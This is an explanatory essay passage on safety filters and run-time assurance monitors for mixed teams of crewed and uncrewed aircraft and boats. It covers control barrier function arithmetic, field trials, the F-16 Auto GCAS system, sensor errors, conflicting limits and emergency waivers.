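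Using different software on each aircraft helps against attacks for a similar reason. W-MSR tolerates up to F members that send false values, and a designer may choose F = 1 because one hijacked aircraft seems like a bad enough case to plan for. But if all five aircraft run the same program, an attacker who finds one flaw may control all five. Programs from different makers are less likely to share the flaw, though a false satellite navigation signal could still cause the same error in all of them.

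These studies cover uncrewed swarms, where no pilot has to remember how each machine behaves. In a mixed team, differences in behaviour burden the crew. If Survey 1 returns to the truck after losing its link but Survey 2 circles in place, the helicopter pilot has to remember which does which when one goes silent. Likewise, if a drone can switch mission software in flight, a fighter pilot who loses contact with it shouldn't have to recall which program it was running to know where it will go.

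## Safety limits that apply whoever is in control

If no program or operator could make a drone fly into a helicopter, the helicopter's pilot wouldn't need to remember which program the drone was running. Engineers work toward this with run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor replaces or corrects any command that would break a safety limit. The monitor restricts what the pilot, the ground operator or the software can do with authority over Survey 1's route, but it doesn't determine which of them has that authority.

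The command comes from a primary controller, which may be too complicated for anyone to verify. The monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle. If the vehicle would stay safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, one simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is

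command carried out = requested command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup command

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, list human operators alongside autonomous software as possible primary controllers, because the monitor needs only the command and the vehicle's state, not the command's source. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the limits again when somebody replaces the software, which would be useful for a drone like the YFQ-44A that can switch programs in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a controller, not excuse the use of one that nobody has reason to trust.

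A vehicle is safe only if it is within its limits and can still stay within them. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it will. A drone that must stay 100 metres from a helicopter has the same problem if it is closing at 35 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 35²/(2 × 5) = 122.5 metres to stop closing, so at 220 metres it still meets the limit but has only 120 metres left. The monitor has to act before that point, while the backup can still succeed.

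### The closest safe command

Switching to a backup discards everything the operator wanted. A gentler monitor, usually called a safety filter, changes the command as little as possible. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the vehicle is inside its limit and zero at the edge. The filter lets h shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

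*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use this simple form, in which γ is a fixed rate. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the requested command.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is 300 metres from a crewed one, the minimum distance is 100 metres, and γ = 0.1 per second. The margin h is 300 − 100 = 200 metres, so the two may close at no more than 0.1 × 200 = 20 metres per second. If the operator orders the uncrewed aircraft to close at 35 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 20. It leaves an order to close at 12 unchanged.

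The limit covers the pair's closing speed, so the crewed aircraft uses up some of it. If the crewed aircraft approaches at 15 metres per second, the uncrewed one may add only 5. As the distance shrinks, it has to stop and then back away:

| Distance | Highest closing speed allowed | What the uncrewed aircraft may add if the crewed one approaches at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
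| 250 m | 15 m/s | 0 |
| 200 m | 10 m/s | It must retreat at 5 m/s |
| 100 m | 0 | It must retreat at 15 m/s |

If both aircraft can follow these speeds, they get ever closer to 100 metres without reaching it.

The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts, and a filter that acts later has to brake harder. With γ = 0.5, the filter would pass the order to close at 35 metres per second unchanged until the aircraft were 170 metres apart. The uncrewed aircraft would then have to brake at 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 metres per second each second, almost twice the acceleration due to gravity. With γ = 0.1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, it would have to brake at only 2 metres per second each second. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters built another way, directly from a set of safe states, typically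 step in only at the edge of that set. Their own design adds a setting like γ so that engineers can choose how early the filter acts.

### When the crewed aircraft turns

The calculation uses the crewed aircraft's current speed, but its pilot may change course at any moment. Suppose the crewed aircraft is flying across the other's path at 40 metres per second, so for now its own motion isn't bringing the two closer. The uncrewed aircraft is 300 metres away and closing at the permitted 20 metres per second when the pilot turns straight towards it.

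The closing speed jumps to 60 metres per second, three times the limit. The filter immediately commands a retreat at 20 metres per second, the uncrewed aircraft's top speed. If reversing takes 3 seconds at a steady rate, the two aircraft are then 180 metres apart. They are still closing at 40 − 20 = 20 metres per second, so they reach the 100-metre limit 4 seconds later. The filter worked correctly, but no command available to it could have kept the aircraft 100 metres apart.

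A more cautious filter always assumes that the pilot is about to turn. It must therefore allow for the crewed aircraft approaching at 40 metres per second, and it lets the uncrewed aircraft approach only when the two are more than 500 metres apart. This uses a lot of airspace to guard against a turn that may not happen. It also doesn't give a complete guarantee, because a slower aircraft can't stay away from a faster one that keeps approaching.

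In the wildfire team, where the limit is 500 metres, such a filter mainly gives people more time to act. When the helicopter and Survey 1 fly head-on at a combined 60 metres per second, γ = 0.1 permits that speed until they are 1,100 metres apart. From there, they would reach the limit in 10 seconds without a filter. With one, Survey 1 slows, turns back and is retreating at full speed by the time they are 700 metres apart, so they reach the limit after about 21 seconds. The ground operator would have about twice as long to call the pilot, who still has to slow down or turn.

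### Three uncrewed boats and a driver

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, tested a cautious safety limit on water. Each uncrewed boat is controlled as if every other vessel will make the worst possible move. The boats therefore don't have to share their plans, but each needs the others' positions and how fast they can move and turn. The mathematics also assumes that a boat can move a point just ahead of its bow, partly by turning, at least as fast as its neighbour can.

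In the test, called a joust, boats start around a 64-metre circle and all cross to the opposite side at once. The researchers simulated 100,000 encounters with each of three methods. One followed the maritime rules of the road (COLREGS), one used only the filter, and one used both.

| Method | Near misses (under 10 m) | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
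| Filter | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter prevented every simulated collision, but all 174 near misses breached the 15-metre separation it was set to maintain. The researchers explain that the filter sometimes has no solution, for instance because boats start too close together or wind and current push them closer. It then relaxes the limit just enough to find a command and steers hard to restore the distance. This is sensible, but it means the filter can't guarantee the separation. Even if the simulation is realistic, zero collisions in 100,000 encounters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000.

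The researchers then ran the joust for about an hour with three different uncrewed boats and one small boat driven by a person. The driver deliberately ignored the rules of the road at times and tried to go straight across. The uncrewed boats avoided the driver and one another. In one round with the filter alone, the largest uncrewed boat made several sharp turns and then turned completely around. Paine and colleagues don't report how many near misses the real boats had. In the simulations, the boats' nominal speeds were only 1 to 2 metres per second.

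The trial shows that boats running the filter can cope with a person who behaves badly, at least at low speed and for an hour. The filter ran only on the uncrewed boats and never changed the driver's commands, so the trial doesn't show how an operator reacts when a filter changes their commands.

#### Filtering a person's own commands

Other recent tests do filter a person's commands, but with a single robot. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter after commands are blended, because blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. For example, a left turn and a right turn around a helicopter can average out to straight ahead. In simulation and in a study where people steered a robot through virtual reality, the filter reduced the time spent in violation of the limits, but did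 not eliminate it, and increased the smallest clearance. Participants said that they felt safer and that the system interfered less.

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a safety filter for a pilot who shares control with automation. The filter adjusts only the automation's input and leaves the pilot's command unchanged. This interferes less with the pilot's authority than altering the pilot's command would, but the automation can offset a dangerous command only as far as its share of the control allows.

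A test of a mixed team would need several vehicles moving at once and a filter on their operators' orders. The boat tests provide evidence about the first condition and the single-robot tests about the second. Neither shows what happens if two operators' orders conflict and both vehicles' filters respond.

### The system that takes over from fighter pilots

Fighter aircraft already have a system that can override the pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time for him to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed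 Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), the system locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery. It compares this path with the shape of the nearby ground, plus an allowance for errors. When the two touch, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

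The pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority. But an override can be dangerous. The student's aircraft was losing at least 900 feet per second, so interrupting the recovery for even a third of a second would have meant losing about 300 more feet of altitude.

#### How many it has saved

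The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, which appears to be the latest official count. An earlier release from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and repeated those figures when it announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes figures of 11 aircraft and 15 people saved.

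The differences matter less than how a save is defined, because someone has to judge that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. This is easy for an unconscious student but harder for a pilot who was awake, as the first pilot saved presumably was. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled that pilot out of a steep gun attack on a ground target a split second before impact.

#### False activations

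The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a count of false activations in service. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights "without a single failure" before the system entered service, according to Air Combat Command. However, a system that always recovers the aircraft when triggered may still trigger at the wrong time.

A ground-collision system can prevent most crashes and still activate often when it isn't needed. Another version of the system prevented 98.5% of simulated crashes, but when engineers ran it against more than 8,000 recorded flights, over 30% of the flights contained unneeded activations, especially near airports.

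#### Why pilots accepted it

The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent a crash. The second goal mattered because pilots had tended to switch off earlier warning systems that gave too many false warnings, and the rate of these crashes hadn't fallen.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, a 1997 test programme had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The results fitted a rule: pilots regarded a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

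Acting this late makes false activations rare, because a conscious pilot with a workable plan will nearly always have pulled up more than 1.5 seconds before the last chance to do so. Because the takeover is brief, an unnecessary activation usually interrupts the pilot for a few seconds without ruining the mission. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, could activate because of one bad sensor while the pilots were flying normally, and it activated repeatedly.

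Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because its recovery resembled what pilots learn to do themselves, and because two arrowheads on the display moved toward each other as an activation approached. Test pilots may be more at ease with new automation than most pilots, but Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that ordinary F-16 pilots generally trusted the system too.

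Both studies raise the concern that pilots might use the arrowheads, which show exactly how close the system is to acting, to fly lower than before. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, but a pilot who relies on the system while taking new risks may have a crash that it does not prevent.

Late intervention also works better for avoiding the ground than for avoiding other aircraft, because terrain doesn't move. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft, which has to allow for what the other pilot might do in the last seconds.

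### When the sensors are wrong

If a monitor's information about the world is wrong, it can block a safe command or allow a fatal one. Designers can add a margin for error. If the distance in the separation example could be wrong by 30 metres, the filter should treat a measured 300 metres as 270, and allow 17 metres per second instead of 20. With this margin, the filter also interferes with some safe orders.

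Auto GCAS has little room for such margins. Errors in its navigation, map and prediction of the recovery must together fit within the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate, which was about 1,350 feet of altitude in the student's dive. A larger allowance would cover more errors but make pilots more likely to switch the system off.

A margin doesn't help with an obstacle the sensor can't detect. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested this case with a legged robot and ropes that its laser sensor couldn't see. The software's weight in the shared command fell from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick, which gave more control to the person who could see the ropes. Videos showed no contact in any trial. The method depends on the operator having a better view than the machine. These operators had an unobstructed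 view of the robot, but wildfire smoke could blind the operator and the cameras at the same time.

A second, independent sensor is usually the better solution for an uncrewed aircraft, but it adds weight and expense. The designers still have to decide what the monitor should do when the two sensors disagree.

### When the limits conflict

Suppose the uncrewed aircraft is 200 metres from the crewed one, which is approaching at 15 metres per second. According to the table, the uncrewed aircraft must retreat at 5 metres per second or more. A hillside is 130 metres behind it, and it must also stay at least 100 metres from that, leaving a margin of 30 metres. With the same γ, it may approach the hillside at no more than 0.1 × 30 = 3 metres per second, so no command satisfies both limits.

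Engineers can look for these dead ends in advance. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) work out conditions under which a filter always has a solution despite the motors' limits. Their results apply to vehicles that linear equations can describe. Such a guarantee often requires the vehicle to stay out of some places or fly slower in them. Survey 1 might have to avoid narrow valleys even on days when the helicopter is not nearby.

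The alternative is to rank the limits and relax the lowest one when they conflict, much as the boats' filters did with their distance. In this example, the aircraft would keep its distance from the crewed aircraft and approach the hillside faster than 3 metres per second. It would have about 4 seconds before it broke the hillside limit too, which might give the pilot enough time to turn away.

In a mixed team, the ranking of the two dangers should depend on who is aboard. An empty drone should hit a hill rather than a crewed helicopter, but the helicopter shouldn't hit the hill to spare a drone. This ranking deliberately sacrifices the drone, so it is acceptable only if nobody is on the hillside. The need for a ranking is also a reason to build one system for both dangers, since two separate monitors could give opposite commands, one to dive below another aircraft and the other to climb away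 from the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners combined ground avoidance and aircraft avoidance for fighters.

### When safe actions are unsafe together

Two vehicles can each choose a safe action and still collide. Suppose Survey 1 and Survey 2 meet head-on, and each filter calculates that a 30-degree turn will clear the other aircraft if that aircraft flies straight. Survey 1 turns left and Survey 2 turns right. Because they face each other, both turn towards the same side and remain on a collision course.

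Even without a turn, two filters can use the same margin twice. If the aircraft are 300 metres apart and each filter treats the other aircraft as stationary, each may approach at 20 metres per second. They then close at 40 metres per second, and each has to brake twice as hard as its designers planned. Halving each aircraft's allowed approach speed fixes this, but makes it slower than necessary when its neighbour really is stationary.

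Airliners handle the turning problem with warning devices that coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends, but this works only if both aircraft have the equipment and a working link. A shared convention, such as "both turn right", needs no link. The boat simulations suggest that a convention and a filter work best together, since adding the rules of the road to the filter cut near misses from 174 to 13 and removed most of the detours. But those rules cover meetings between two vessels, and a boat that gives way to one vessel as required may turn into the path of another. The filter has to handle those cases, and crews have to learn and follow the convention.

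### Breaking a limit to save a life

In a hypothetical rescue, a firefighter has collapsed in thick smoke, and the pilot of the helicopter coming to lift him out can't see him. Survey 1 has a thermal camera and could guide the helicopter from 300 metres away, but its filter keeps it at least 500 metres away, so a limit meant to protect people may lead to a death.

The team could give Survey 1 an outer limit of 500 metres for normal work, which people may waive, and an inner limit of 100 metres that holds whatever anyone orders. If people waive the outer limit, Survey 1 would follow the rule in the separation example, which lets it close at up to 20 metres per second when it is 300 metres away.

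The helicopter pilot should have the final say on the waiver, because the pilot bears most of the added risk. The ground operator can request it, and the software should end it automatically after a few minutes and tell the whole team when it begins and ends. But if the request and the answer take 15 seconds, the firefighter spends 15 more seconds in the smoke.

Waivers also tend to become routine. If an operator gets one for every slightly better photograph, the limit is in effect 100 metres, and the filter has much less time to respond when the helicopter turns. The team could count waivers and review them after each fire. If most were justified, the 500-metre limit is probably too strict, and changing it would be better than continuing to override it.

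The inner limit is harder to defend in principle, since nobody can foresee every emergency. It is still reasonable for the distance between a drone and a helicopter, because a collision would probably kill the helicopter's crew and end the rescue. A limit that protects only the drone should be easier to override. For example, the operator should be able to order Survey 1 to land on a burning slope if that would get a radio to a trapped crew.
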